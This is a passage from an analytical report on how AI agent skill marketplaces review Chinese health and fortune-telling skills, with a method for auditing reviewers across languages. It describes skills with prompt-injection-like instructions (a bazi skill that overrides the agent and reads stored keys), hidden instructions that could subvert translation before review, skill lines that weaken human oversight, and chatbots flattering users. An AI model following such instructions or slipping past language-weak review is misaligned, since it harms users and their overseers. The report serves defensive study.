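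- **United States:** Federal law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules if it is for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. OpenClaw for Doctor might qualify, but Symptom Check is for patients and couldn't use that exemption. Regulators do leave some low-risk patient software alone.

Calling a skill "educational" may not settle its legal status if the rest of the text offers diagnoses and doses. Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because a regulator has to find someone responsible. ClawHub's reviews of TCM Diagnosis and Chinese Medicine CN both noted that the skill had no homepage and that its source or author's qualifications were unclear.

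### The value of advice in the user's own language

Health information in a familiar language can be very useful, especially where doctors are scarce. Someone who reads only Hausa gains little from an excellent answer in English. Chatbots may also be more accurate than search engines. Wu and colleagues cite research in which language models answered about 80% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, while search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly.

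The case for using a leading model for general questions in Chinese or Arabic is therefore fairly strong, provided that users don't change their medicines on its advice alone. There is only a weak case for using the small models tested in Hausa. A skill could improve their answers by supplying national guidelines in Hausa, but a model that performs poorly in the language might misinterpret those too.

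Correct advice can also differ between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave women in India information about sexual and reproductive health. A test based on Western standards marked down some suitable answers, for example because the dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. An English-speaking reviewer could make the same mistake with a translated Hindi skill.

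Experts disagree about how much medical answers should vary with the user's language and culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. These groups can still agree on a lot, since a drug works the same way whatever the language, but screening guidelines can differ between countries. Bui and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found no study that had tested whether consistent or adapted answers serve patients better.

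## Skills that tell fortunes

Marketplaces offer skills that tell fortunes by several traditional methods, and many of these skills are in Chinese. In the reviews described below, ClawHub looked closely at where users' birth details went and whether a skill's code matched its description. It commented on the readings much less often, mostly to advise users to treat them as entertainment.

Studies of AI fortune-telling have found mostly mild effects, such as a user putting off a resignation. But the studies mainly cover short-term effects in China, and their subjects used chatbots directly rather than through installed skills.

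### The main kinds

Bazi ("eight characters") is a fortune-telling method based on the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth. Each of these becomes a pair of characters called a pillar, and the diviner interprets how the four pillars relate to one another. Bazi seems to be the most popular method among Chinese users of AI. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts, and about two-thirds of the posts that specified a method mentioned bazi.

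I Ching skills cast one of 64 hexagrams (figures of six broken or unbroken lines) and interpret the passage about it in the I Ching, an ancient Chinese classic. The skill in ClawHub's *Yi* (2026) does this with Python code on the user's computer. Another, which ClawHub reviewed in April, also searches the web to cross-check the result.

Temple-lot skills imitate a ritual in which a worshipper shakes a numbered stick out of a container and receives the verse with that number. Tarot skills draw cards and interpret them. ClawHub's *Let Fate Decide* (2026) describes a tarot skill that draws cards with cryptographically secure random numbers and takes the interpretations from text files in its folder.

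Skill authors often appeal to expertise or tradition. Remote OpenClaw's *BaZi Skill* (2026) refers to nine classical texts. ClawKit's *zhouyi-divination* combines several methods and has eight "experts", presumably all played by the same language model, discuss each case.

### From a birth date to advice on marriage

The skill in ClawHub's *Bazi Fortune Analysis* has the agent act as a senior master who can advise on marriage, money, health, children and exams. ClawHub's *bazi-fortune-analysis* (2026) reviews what appears to be an earlier version. Its steps are below, with an example worked out by the usual rules of bazi.

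1. The agent asks for the user's sex and the date, time and place of birth. If the user isn't sure of the time, the skill suggests inferring it from appearance and personality.
2. The agent converts the birth time to the traditional calendar. It has to use true solar time, which depends on the sun's position at the birthplace. In Ürümqi, in the far west of China, clocks run about two hours ahead of the sun, so an agent that ignored the place could easily choose the wrong hour pillar.
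3. It works out the four pillars. For a woman born in eastern China at 8:30 on 15 June 1990, they are gengwu (year), renwu (month), xinhai (day) and renchen (hour).
4. It interprets the balance of wood, fire, earth, metal and water in the chart. The first character of the day pillar represents the person, and in this case it is xin, a form of metal. Metal cuts wood, so wood represents her money. Fire melts metal, so fire represents her husband.
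5. It compares the chart with longer and yearly cycles of luck, then gives a reading on each topic.

Anyone can check the four pillars against a calendar, but nobody can check the marriage advice that way. The skill contains no code and doesn't explain the calculation, so the model has to do the arithmetic itself or find another tool. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports many complaints on Chinese social media that the DeepSeek chatbot had drawn up the wrong chart.

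Even a skill's own examples can be wrong. In skills.sh's *bazi*, the sample chart for noon on 1 January 2020 uses the year pillar for the Rat instead of the Pig. Bazi practitioners usually start the year in early February, and even the Lunar New Year didn't arrive until 25 January. The month pillar is also wrong, because it belongs to autumn. A second sample gives someone born at 8:30 the pillar for the period from 9 to 11.

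ClawHub rated bazi-fortune-analysis benign with high confidence on 10 April. It noted that the skill didn't explain how to do the calculation, but its only concern was that the agent might send birth details to an outside service to look up the time zone. A month earlier, ClawHub's *BaZi Calculator* (2026) had rated another skill suspicious because its code needed a software library that the author hadn't declared. That skill calculated charts with code, so it was probably less likely to get them wrong.

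The same method can also lead to very different advice. skills.sh's *bazi-mingli* covers marriage prospects and "health vulnerabilities", with a disclaimer that the readings are advisory. ClawKit's *bazi-reading* rules out medical, legal and financial advice from the start and presents the reading as cultural reflection. A user deciding whether to sell a flat would be safer with the second skill, even if both produced the same chart.

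### Verdicts about data and code

On 13 April, ClawHub gave a Chinese bazi skill a "Review" verdict because it sent the user's name, sex and birth date to an outside server without encryption. Anyone who intercepted the connection could read these details, and ClawHub didn't know who ran the server. It advised users not to enter real personal details unless they trusted the service. In *bazi*, ahaofan's instructions for what seems to be the same skill, the name is optional and defaults to Zhang San, a Chinese equivalent of John Smith. The catalogue ClawKit labelled this skill "Official Verified" in an entry updated on 1 May, which still showed the unencrypted address.

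ClawHub's *BaZi Insight Report* (2026) gave a more favourable rating, benign, to a skill that sends an email address, sex and time of birth to a company's server to open a checkout for a report. It did so because connecting to the server matched the skill's stated purpose. Neither verdict concerned the fortune reading itself.

The skill in ClawHub's *Bazi Pro* (2026) got a "suspicious" rating on 8 March, partly because it read a settings file where OpenClaw users may keep access keys for other services. It also told the agent to put the skill's rules first and not to summarise or reformat the reading, which ClawHub treated as a form of prompt injection. Having to pass on a reading unchanged could also make the advice worse, because the agent can't soften a frightening prediction or add a warning.

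In ClawHub's *Liuyao Bagua* (2026), the reviewer saw only part of an I Ching skill's script but still rated the skill benign, with medium confidence. It told users to check the rest for hidden network calls, which is little help to anyone who can't read Python. It also accepted that the script matched the skill's name, although Liuyao readings traditionally start with coin tosses and this skill starts from a birth date. Some practitioners cast hexagrams from dates, so this may not be a mistake, but someone who knew the practice would probably have asked about it.

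Skills with no code tend to pass security reviews easily, and the two ratings described here cover only security. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *bazi* (2026) rated a skill on skills.sh safe because it contained no code, malicious patterns or attempts to access private data. This may be the skill with the wrong sample charts, since its description matches. agentskill.sh's *bazi-fortune* gave a different bazi skill a security score of 100 out of 100.

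ClawHub's reviews also found ordinary faults. In March, *Huangxianshi Divination* (2026) questioned a lot-drawing skill that had mismatched file names and a script that checked a weather site, then waited until sunrise. That month, *Zhouyi Bazi Analysis* (2026) passed a reference skill on classical texts but advised users to verify its quotations if they needed scholarly sources.

### Verdicts that mention the readings

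When ClawHub does comment on the readings, it usually describes them as entertainment. On 26 March, it passed a humorous skill in which a lobster tells fortunes. The rule-based scanner had nothing to analyse because the skill was all prose. ClawHub suggested adding an entertainment-only disclaimer if users might follow the advice in serious decisions. ClawHub's *Fortune Teller* (2026) describes a benign skill as "entertainment-focused".

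ClawHub's *Huangdaxian Lingqian* (2026) looked more closely at the content of a skill named after Wong Tai Sin, a deity with a well-known temple in Hong Kong. The skill's author promised all 100 fortune lots, but the files contained only some and referred users to websites for the rest. ClawHub warned that the agent might therefore make up verses. It still gave the skill a "Pass" and advised users to treat readings about health and money as entertainment.

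The most useful warning came from the scanner SkillSpector, which flagged that the phrase "帮我算" could activate a Chinese tarot skill. The phrase can mean "tell my fortune" or "work this out for me", so a user who wanted help with a loan calculation might get a tarot reading. On the same page, ClawHub told users not to rely on tarot for medical, legal, financial or crisis decisions.

| Skill | Date in 2026 | Verdict | Main reason | Comment on the readings |
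|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhouyi Bazi Analysis | 4 March | Benign | Reads only its own files | Verify quotations if needed |
| Bazi Pro | 8 March | Suspicious | Reads stored keys, overrides the agent | None |
| Bazi, on skills.sh | 10 March | Safe | No code | None |
| Liuyao Bagua | 16 March | Benign | Visible code looked harmless | Calls the skill entertainment |
| Lobster fortune-teller | 26 March | Benign | Only produces text | Suggests a disclaimer |
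| bazi-fortune-analysis | 10 April | Benign | Instructions match the purpose | None |
| Unencrypted bazi skill | 13 April | Review | Exposes personal details | None |
| Huangdaxian Lingqian | 5 May | Pass | No access to private data | Missing lots, treat as entertainment |

Although these skills are not a random sample, the table shows that the overall verdict depends little on the advice they give. Bazi Pro and the unencrypted skill could have received the same ratings with cautious, sensible readings. A skill that told users to leave their spouses could still have been rated benign if it kept their birth details private.

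ClawHub may also hold fortune-telling to a lower standard than medicine. On 8 April, it rated the famous-doctor skill suspicious because the skill didn't write the prescriptions it promised. The same day, ClawHub's *Aether Tarot* (2026) passed a tarot skill whose code couldn't draw or interpret cards, noting only that the model would probably generate the readings itself. A lower standard makes sense if people use tarot as a game, but less sense if they use it to make decisions.

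### Who uses AI to tell fortunes

AI fortune-telling is popular in China, though nobody seems to have a good count of users. Lu reports in *Why Chinese youth embrace AI for fortune-telling* that a hashtag about fortune-telling with DeepSeek had more than 55 million views. One user paid 60 yuan, about US$9, for an app's full report. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *把生辰八字喂给AI的年轻人，只是想要一个答案* (2026), cites a survey by the company iiMedia in which 18.29% of consumers favoured products from the "metaphysics and good luck economy". That category is broader than AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use chatbots for fortune-telling.

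Commercial services are also appearing. *Can AI-powered platforms like Tian Qi transform Chinese astrology?* (Yu, 2026) describes a platform that was trained on real consultations and took less than two months to build.

Many users take the readings at least partly seriously. Li and colleagues collected 23,340 comments on the platform Xiaohongshu up to April 2025 and used a DeepSeek model to classify them. About 43% expressed some belief in the readings' accuracy and 18% expressed disbelief, but only 9.5% expressed strong belief. Of the posts that Lin and colleagues studied, 28% expressed trust and 36% scepticism. These figures may overstate belief among the general public, because people who post about fortune-telling are probably keener on it and accurate predictions make better stories than failed ones.

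Vague statements can also seem personal because readers fill in the details, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees responded to a warning about the kidneys by resolving to go to bed earlier. According to Huxiu, some people consult AI three or four times a week, enter the same birth details into three models and believe the answer they like best.

### Documented and plausible harm

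The best-documented effect is on the timing of decisions. Among the 20 people Lin and colleagues interviewed, one delayed a resignation, one suspended investments and one postponed a competition after consulting a model. The person who delayed resigning had been worried about leaving and had received advice not to quit in 2025. The reading seems to have reinforced that worry, and nobody can tell whether staying was a mistake.

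Seventeen of the participants also rated their confidence about some future matter, such as a romance or a diet, before and after a reading. Their ratings changed by about 9.5 percentage points on average and by 30 at most, and five people's ratings didn't change. The study had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their ratings simply because they had spent time thinking about the question.

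Some readings cause distress. About 3.6% of the posts expressed worry, including one from a user who asked what to do after their chatbot predicted a divorce. Flattery was more common in the interviews, where 17 people noticed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations. Two of them welcomed this because it gave them confidence.

Evidence of more serious harm comes from fortune-telling without chatbots. Lin and colleagues cite case reports from 2015 and 2020 of people addicted to fortune-telling, and a 2022 study in which favourable predictions increased men's financial risk-taking. AI fortune-telling could plausibly have similar effects, and it is cheaper and always available. Li and colleagues warn that repeated checking could worsen anxiety and that people might hand over important decisions about work or relationships.

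Skills could make repeated checking even easier. ClawHub's *Daily Bazi Analysis* (2026) describes a skill that keeps a profile of the user and produces daily readings, which ClawHub rated benign. Mondoo's *The skill is vulnerable to prompt and command* describes another skill that can schedule daily fortunes. That skill's installation name is "university-applications", so a student looking for help with an application might install it by mistake.

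About 4% of the comments that Li and colleagues collected concerned health, pregnancy or periods. This is a smaller topic, but the stakes can be higher because someone might trust a favourable reading and put off a test, although neither study documents such a case. The studies also didn't measure delusion-like beliefs, so they can't show whether AI readings cause or worsen them.

Selling is better documented. Human diviners advertise in the comments under posts about DeepSeek, sometimes by calling the model inaccurate and praising an unnamed master. One offered, for a few dozen yuan, to explain how to avoid pitfalls and "make up deficiencies". The comments are evidence of the marketing, but they don't show whether customers lost much money or got what they paid for. A skill could also sell services this way, by predicting bad luck and then recommending a paid remedy. None of the verdicts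 above describes a skill that sells charms or cures.

### Rules on superstition

ClawHub evidently allows fortune-telling, since it has published and passed many such skills. Its ban on fraud might cover a skill that invented a curse and charged to remove it. But the risk categories on later audit pages from OpenClaw concern security, so neither the ban nor the categories cover a sincere but harmful reading, just as neither covers well-meant medical advice.

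Apple's App Store guidelines have long listed fortune-telling among the categories that already have too many apps. Apple rejects new ones unless they offer something unique and of high quality. The rule may keep out some poor apps, but it is meant to prevent clutter and doesn't set a standard for the advice these apps give.

China's rules are stricter. In April 2025, the country's internet regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, the targets included AI fortune-telling and divination that deceive internet users and "spread superstitious ideas". The regulator listed these practices under false information, alongside pseudo-scientific claims about medicine and finance. The wording applies more clearly to someone who publishes misleading predictions than to someone who asks for a private reading, and it is unclear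 whether it covers someone who writes a downloadable skill.

The campaign's published totals give little information about fortune-telling. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that the first phase dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including agents, but fortune-telling belonged to the second phase. China began another campaign in April 2026, which Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes as covering disinformation, harm to minors and distortions of traditional culture. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports action against more than 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps but gives no separate figure for fortune-telling.

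A national standard in force since November 2025 requires model providers to use technical measures to bring their models' output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Providers must also answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or unhealthy content. The standard therefore seems to require an answer to a bazi question, but a traditional answer would hardly reflect scientific knowledge. A provider could perhaps meet both requirements by explaining the tradition without endorsing its predictions.

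Li and colleagues describe AI divination in China as a grey area that platforms largely manage themselves. Some chatbots filter occult content, but users can often get a reading by wording the request carefully. Social platforms may flag the Chinese term for fortune-telling, so people instead write *xuanxue*, an old name for a school of philosophy that now covers all kinds of mysticism. A marketplace that searched only for the official term would miss many of these skills.

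### The case for leaving it alone

Divination is an old cultural practice and, for some people, part of their religion. Liu, in *‘Cyber Divination’ (saibo xuanxue)*, sees online divination as a space for self-cultivation, shared storytelling and relief from anxiety. Staunton (2026), in *After my friend lost his job, he asked AI what came next*, presents AI as a new medium for some of China's oldest beliefs. A company that banned divination would be making a religious judgement for its users, and it would have to explain why it allowed tarot but not temple lots, or the reverse.

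Some users benefit without believing the predictions. A student preparing for an entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings reduced anxiety even though they weren't real. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees felt less drained by office politics after a model suggested treating work as an "observation game". AI readings can also cost much less than a human master's, and users can ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask in person.

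These are good reasons not to ban fortune-telling, but they don't justify ignoring what a skill tells people to do. A reviewer can accept a tarot reading about a new romance and still object if the skill tells a user to stop taking medicine, borrow money or pay to lift a curse. The same objection would apply to an astrology skill in English, and the reviewer can make it without deciding whether tarot works.

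A disclaimer such as "for entertainment only" is a poor substitute for that kind of review. Lin and colleagues think that brief disclaimers may have limited effect and suggest asking users what other factors matter to their decision. The note on a ClawHub audit page is probably even less effective, because the agent may not repeat it during a reading.

### Leniency and severity

A reviewer from outside the culture might see a harmless game where users see real guidance, or mistake ordinary ritual language for manipulation. The ClawHub verdicts seem mostly lenient. Its reviewer passed skills that offered advice on marriage and money, and it described readings as entertainment even though many Chinese users give them some credence. China's regulator would probably be stricter about superstition, and a bazi practitioner would be less forgiving of a wrong chart.

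There is less evidence of severity. A classifier cited by Mondoo was 97% confident that the "university-applications" skill contained prompt injection. Fortune-telling skills often contain instructions for the agent to become a master and follow strict rules, which could resemble an attack to a classifier trained on few examples of the genre. But this skill also runs scripts with user-supplied text and has a misleading name, so the warning may well be justified.

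ClawHub also rated tarot skills with English titles benign, so its verdicts don't show that it treats Chinese traditions differently from Western ones. It may be lenient because its reviews barely cover advice. Chinese users could still be affected more if they are more likely to take a bazi reading seriously than English speakers are to take a tarot reading seriously. No study seems to have compared the two groups.

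A reviewer can be lenient about a fortune-telling skill's advice and still disrespect the practice. A worshipper who draws a Wong Tai Sin lot may regard the verse as an answer from a deity, and would object to a model inventing one. ClawHub caught the missing lots because the skill's own file described the set as incomplete. To check the wording of the verses that were included, it would have needed a reliable copy of the originals and someone who could read them.

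## Ways to test and equalise review across languages

Nobody appears to have published a skill reviewer's accuracy by language, but most of what is needed to measure it already exists. Public collections contain thousands of skills labelled harmful or harmless, and anyone can run a copy of ClawHub's review. A tester could translate some of those skills, add others originally written in each language, have native speakers check the labels, and compare the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity across languages.

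If the test found a gap, translating skills into English before review would be the remedy with the most evidence. Translation usually helps, but it can soften or drop the harmful part of a text. No law or standard seems to require agent marketplaces to report review quality by language.

### Which skills to test

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 test cases chosen from 62,652 marketplace skills. The public subset on Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* has 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal skills, and its licence allows non-commercial translation.

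These skills may be too easy for a language test. Using the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, Tencent's scanner had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, consistent with missing one of the 390 malicious or suspicious skills and wrongly flagging 11 of the 166 normal ones. A reviewer could be noticeably worse at reading Korean and still catch cases this obvious. The audit therefore also needs skills that are harder to judge, like those in Xiong and Zhang's sample, where ClawHub's model reviewer caught about 61% of the problems.

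It also needs plenty of harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 13 public sources and includes the text of 7,500 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. In its tests, trained detectors kept their sensitivity high by also flagging many unfamiliar harmless skills, while ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills. Liu and colleagues have released the pools of skills from their M-SQE study, including hundreds of machine translations. These pools could supply harmless examples once native speakers have checked them.

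An audit should avoid near-identical skills, because 50 copies of one malicious skill amount to only one test of a reviewer. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* sorted such skills into families, and an audit could take one skill from each. The audit should also include some well-meant skills that give dangerous advice, such as wrong drug doses, and report their results separately.

### Translations that keep the harm

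A translation has to preserve what makes a skill harmful without making the harm more obvious. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept file names, web addresses and amounts unchanged when they translated users' requests, and didn't let translations add urgency or permission. Two models from different companies compared the meanings. A person also read all 580 texts in the original plan, including English rewordings, and corrected one. But nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so the checks on those versions were weaker.

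Translation errors can distort the measured gap between languages. When Nawal and colleagues applied a stricter check to their Igbo requests, only 202 of 296 passed, and the gap with English fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in other languages, but that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. It would therefore make sense to check the translation of the harmful passage in every skill and recheck any skill with a surprising result.

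Machine translation is cheap. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, projected that translating 2,113 test items into 11 languages would cost about $97, or less than half a cent per translation. Using a model that made fewer formatting errors in a pilot would have cost about $145. Skills are usually longer than these items, so they would cost more to translate.

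The same project shows why somebody has to check the translations. In two of its seven collections, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first. About 1.2% of the items audited later were still in English, although they had passed the format checks. Some models also refused to translate harmful requests. If auditors dropped such items without reporting it, the translated set of skills would be milder than the English original.

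The human check can follow the simple method in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), where native speakers rated 50 translated prompts in each language from 1 to 5 for how natural they sounded and how well they kept the original meaning.

### Running the reviewer and judging its answers

OpenClaw's ClawScan lets testers run a whole benchmark through a copy of ClawHub's review. ClawHub has changed its scanners several times, so testers would need to record the exact version.

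One run per skill isn't enough, because models can change their verdicts for trivial reasons. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing differed. The study ran many of the guards three times and included six English rewordings of each request, which helped separate the effect of language from that of wording.

A flag should count as a catch only if the reviewer identified the actual problem. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* looked at individual lines that might affect human oversight of an agent. With its language model on, SkillSpector flagged 90% of the skills in which the chosen line weakened oversight, but also 85% of those in which the line was irrelevant. Counting every flagged skill would make the scanner look very sensitive, and even a complaint that a skill is in Chinese would count as a successful detection.

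Two native speakers should label each skill without seeing the scanners' results. They need precise instructions, because stricter labelling by the Korean annotators could be mistaken for a difference between languages. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, a person and a model labelled whether an instruction applied only under certain conditions. Their agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.75 after the researchers clarified the rules, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having bilingual annotators label some skills in both languages would help keep the standard the same.

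A tester without human labels could still measure consistency, which *MrGuard* (2025) defines as the share of matching texts that get the same verdict in both languages. This is an easy way to find suspicious differences, but it can't show which verdict is right.

### How many skills the audit needs

Suppose the reviewer catches 61% of harmful skills in English, and the tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 45% in Korean. The usual choices are a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it does. With separate sets of English and Korean skills, the number of harmful skills needed in each language is approximately

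n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The calculation 7.85 × (0.2379 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0256 gives 149 harmful skills per language.

Matched translations usually reduce this number. If the reviewer sees the same skill in both languages, only the skills that it catches in one language and misses in the other provide evidence of a gap. Let b be the share caught only in English and c the share caught only in Korean. The number of pairs needed is then approximately

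n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

The fall from 61% to 45% fixes b − c at 16 points, but b and c can vary.

| Caught only in English | Caught only in Korean | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0% | 42 |
| 20% | 4% | 66 |
| 25% | 9% | 97 |
| 33.6% | 17.6% | 149 |

In the last row, the verdicts on the two versions are unrelated, so matching saves nothing. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, needs slightly more pairs, for example 72 instead of 66 in the second row. Since nobody knows b and c in advance, a pilot with 30 or 40 pairs would be a sensible start.

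Skills originally written in Korean have no English version to compare against, so they need the larger sample. Xiong and Zhang's published rates imply that about 39% of the skills in their pool should have been flagged. If the same share held for Chinese skills on ClawHub, a tester would have to label about 380 of them to find 149 with problems. Two annotators who each labelled every skill, at 15 minutes per skill, would spend about 190 hours in total. At the same rate, the 200 or so Korean skills that the M-SQE audit found would include only about 78 with problems, so Korean speakers would have to write additional test skills.

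The tester needs to calculate the sample size for false alarms separately. Detecting a fall in specificity from 81% to 71% would take 283 harmless skills in each of two independent groups. Testing more languages also raises the risk of finding at least one difference by chance. With five languages, each tested at the 5% level, that risk is about 23% if the tests are independent. Testing each language at the 1% level would lower the risk to about 5%, but would raise the number of harmful skills needed from 149 to 222.

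### Translating before scanning

A marketplace could translate each skill into English and give the translation to its usual reviewer. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach on toxic comments in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. But it beat classifiers trained on the same kind of comments in only 3 of 7 languages. Skill reviewers are probably more like the ready-made classifiers, since hardly anyone has trained them on non-English skills.

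The study gives mixed evidence on whether translation helps in low-resource languages. When the researchers used the same two classifiers throughout, translation helped more in languages with more text. But when the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged the comments, translation improved its accuracy in 6 of 7 low-resource languages. The benefit therefore depends on whether the translator or the reviewer is worse at the language.

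Translation can also lose the harmful meaning. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026), translating questions back into English before a safety check didn't bring the expected improvement, possibly because an earlier translation had already softened their intent. The same model translated and judged the questions, so the cause is uncertain. *Translate, then Detect* found that Llama refused to translate some toxic comments. Extra training on translation fixed the refusals that people checked, but it could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

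A hidden instruction in a skill could also tell the translating model to leave out the dangerous sentence. It would be safer to review the original as well and flag the skill if either version looks harmful. If each review caught 45% of harmful skills and their errors were unrelated, the two together would catch about 70%. But if each correctly passed 81% of harmless skills, the two together would pass only about 66%. In practice the errors would overlap, so both the gain and the loss would be smaller.

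Translating skills is cheap. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), translating every question first roughly doubled the cost per question to $0.00385, including $0.00184 for the translation. At the same prices, translating a 3,000-token skill would cost about 3 cents, so translating all roughly 9,800 Chinese skills on ClawHub would cost about $300. Reviewing the translations would cost more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

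### Training reviewers in more languages

Classifiers trained mainly on English can miss most harmful requests in other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) tested an NVIDIA classifier that caught 70% of harmful requests in English but only 11% to 24% in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Japanese. NVIDIA's recent multilingual classifiers have much smaller gaps between languages, but those results come from different tests, so training may not explain all of the difference.

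Developers can limit the training data they need by choosing languages carefully. The classifier in *CREST* was meant to cover 100 languages but was trained on only 13, all with plenty of text and selected to represent groups of similar languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* used translations of harmful examples paired with similar harmless ones, and its translation instructions covered details such as script and politeness. Its developers held back 10% of the data in languages with plenty of text and up to 70% in those with the least, to measure how well the classifier generalised.

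A marketplace could do the same with skills, but it would have to keep the skills used for training out of the audit. Before that, it could try improving the reviewer's instructions. More specific questions made a large difference in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, but that test was in English, so the improvement might not carry over to Korean.

### Native speakers and medical specialists

Native speakers can catch mistakes that both a model and its translator make, and they can write new test skills. No study seems to have measured how many more harmful skills a marketplace would catch by employing native speakers. The audit could measure this if some native speakers reviewed skills under normal time limits and others established the correct labels.

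Health skills would also need a specialist's review. If 200 of ClawHub's Chinese skills gave health advice and each took an hour to check, the first round would take 200 hours. The specialist would have to review a skill again whenever its author changed the advice. Reading the file might not be enough, because many health skills leave most of the answer to the model, so a doctor or pharmacist could also run the skill on a few standard cases, such as chest pain or a dangerous combination of medicines.

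Reviewing each skill this way would be expensive, and no one has measured the benefit. It still seems worthwhile for skills that recommend doses or decide when a patient should go to hospital.

### Labels and limits on what a skill may do

A marketplace could use a label to tell users that it hasn't tested its review in a skill's language. OpenClaw's verdict page for the skill TranslateFlow already lists the verdict, the confidence, the reviewing model and some guidance, so adding a line about language would take almost no work. If a model had read the skill but nobody knew how well the model understood Korean, "not tested in Korean" would be more accurate than "not reviewed".

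The label's effect on users is unknown. Some would ignore it, and attackers could use it to find languages with weak review. But attackers can already test ClawScan themselves, while ordinary users have no easy way to learn of the weakness. The label should also appear in the skill's language, because the people most likely to install the skill may not understand a warning in English.

Limits on what a skill may do don't depend on anyone understanding its text. If software prevents a recipe skill from sending files, a malicious sentence in Amharic can't make the agent send them through that skill. The limit has to be enforced outside the model. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* estimates that 5.8% of English skills contain an instruction that weakens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking. About 70% of such instructions apply unconditionally.

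No one has measured how much such limits would reduce a gap between languages. Strict limits can also stop a useful skill from working, and frequent permission requests annoy users. The limits don't prevent bad advice, such as a wrong dose or a frightening fortune, because an agent needs no special permission to give it.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a reporting duty, but it requires only the largest platforms to break down their figures by language. Other platforms, except small businesses, have to report overall error rates. The EU already applies the Act to app stores, so it could probably apply it to a skill marketplace too. But even a very large marketplace would only have to report on official EU languages, which don't include Chinese, Korean or Hindi.

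Security standards for skills are very new. According to Tencent, OWASP released its list of the ten main risks of agent skills in April 2026. Reviewers can use the list to decide what to look for, but it doesn't oblige marketplaces to publish error rates. Koc and colleagues also mention the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The framework treats trustworthiness as a matter of governance and measurement, but it is voluntary.

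Marketplaces could be required to publish a short report for each language with more than, say, 100 skills. It would give the number of skills reviewed, the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, the number of test skills and the date of the test, with separate figures for security and health advice. For languages with fewer skills, the marketplace could state that it had no reliable estimate of the reviewer's accuracy.

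Koc and colleagues describe a "Skill Card" that ClawHub's review produces along with the verdict. The card could list the languages in which ClawHub has tested the review. OpenClaw already checks proposed changes to ClawHub's scanning against part of SkillTrustBench before accepting them. Adding translated skills to that check would show whether a change that improved results in English had made them worse in, for example, Korean.

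### The burden on small communities

Stricter checks could do damage in languages that have few skills. If a reviewer wrongly blocks an English spreadsheet skill, the user can probably find dozens of others. If the skill is in Korean, there may be no alternative, and a volunteer who wrote it in an evening may not bother to appeal.

False alarms can rise sharply outside English. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails in each language. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English, but an average of 24.1% after translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 10.0% to 13.7%. These models are old, but the results show why a marketplace shouldn't simply lower its threshold for flagging skills in other languages. Ordinary formatting can also cause false alarms.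 *I Scanned 2,000 OpenClaw Skills for Malicious Patterns* reports that a scanner wrongly flagged invisible spaces, often used as separators in Chinese formatting, as hidden text.

The supply of non-English skill files may be larger than the M-SQE audit suggests. An automatic detector in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* classified 14.4% of the distinct skill files from GitHub as non-English, which would be about 270,000 files. Such detectors make mistakes on technical text, and the files are probably spread very unevenly across languages, so this figure is weak evidence that many exist in Hindi or Swahili.

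The objection is strongest against rules that burden authors, such as requiring an English translation or holding every skill until a native speaker has read it. It is much weaker against an audit, a better reviewer or a translation that the marketplace pays for. A more accurate reviewer would also raise fewer false alarms, which would benefit authors in small languages.

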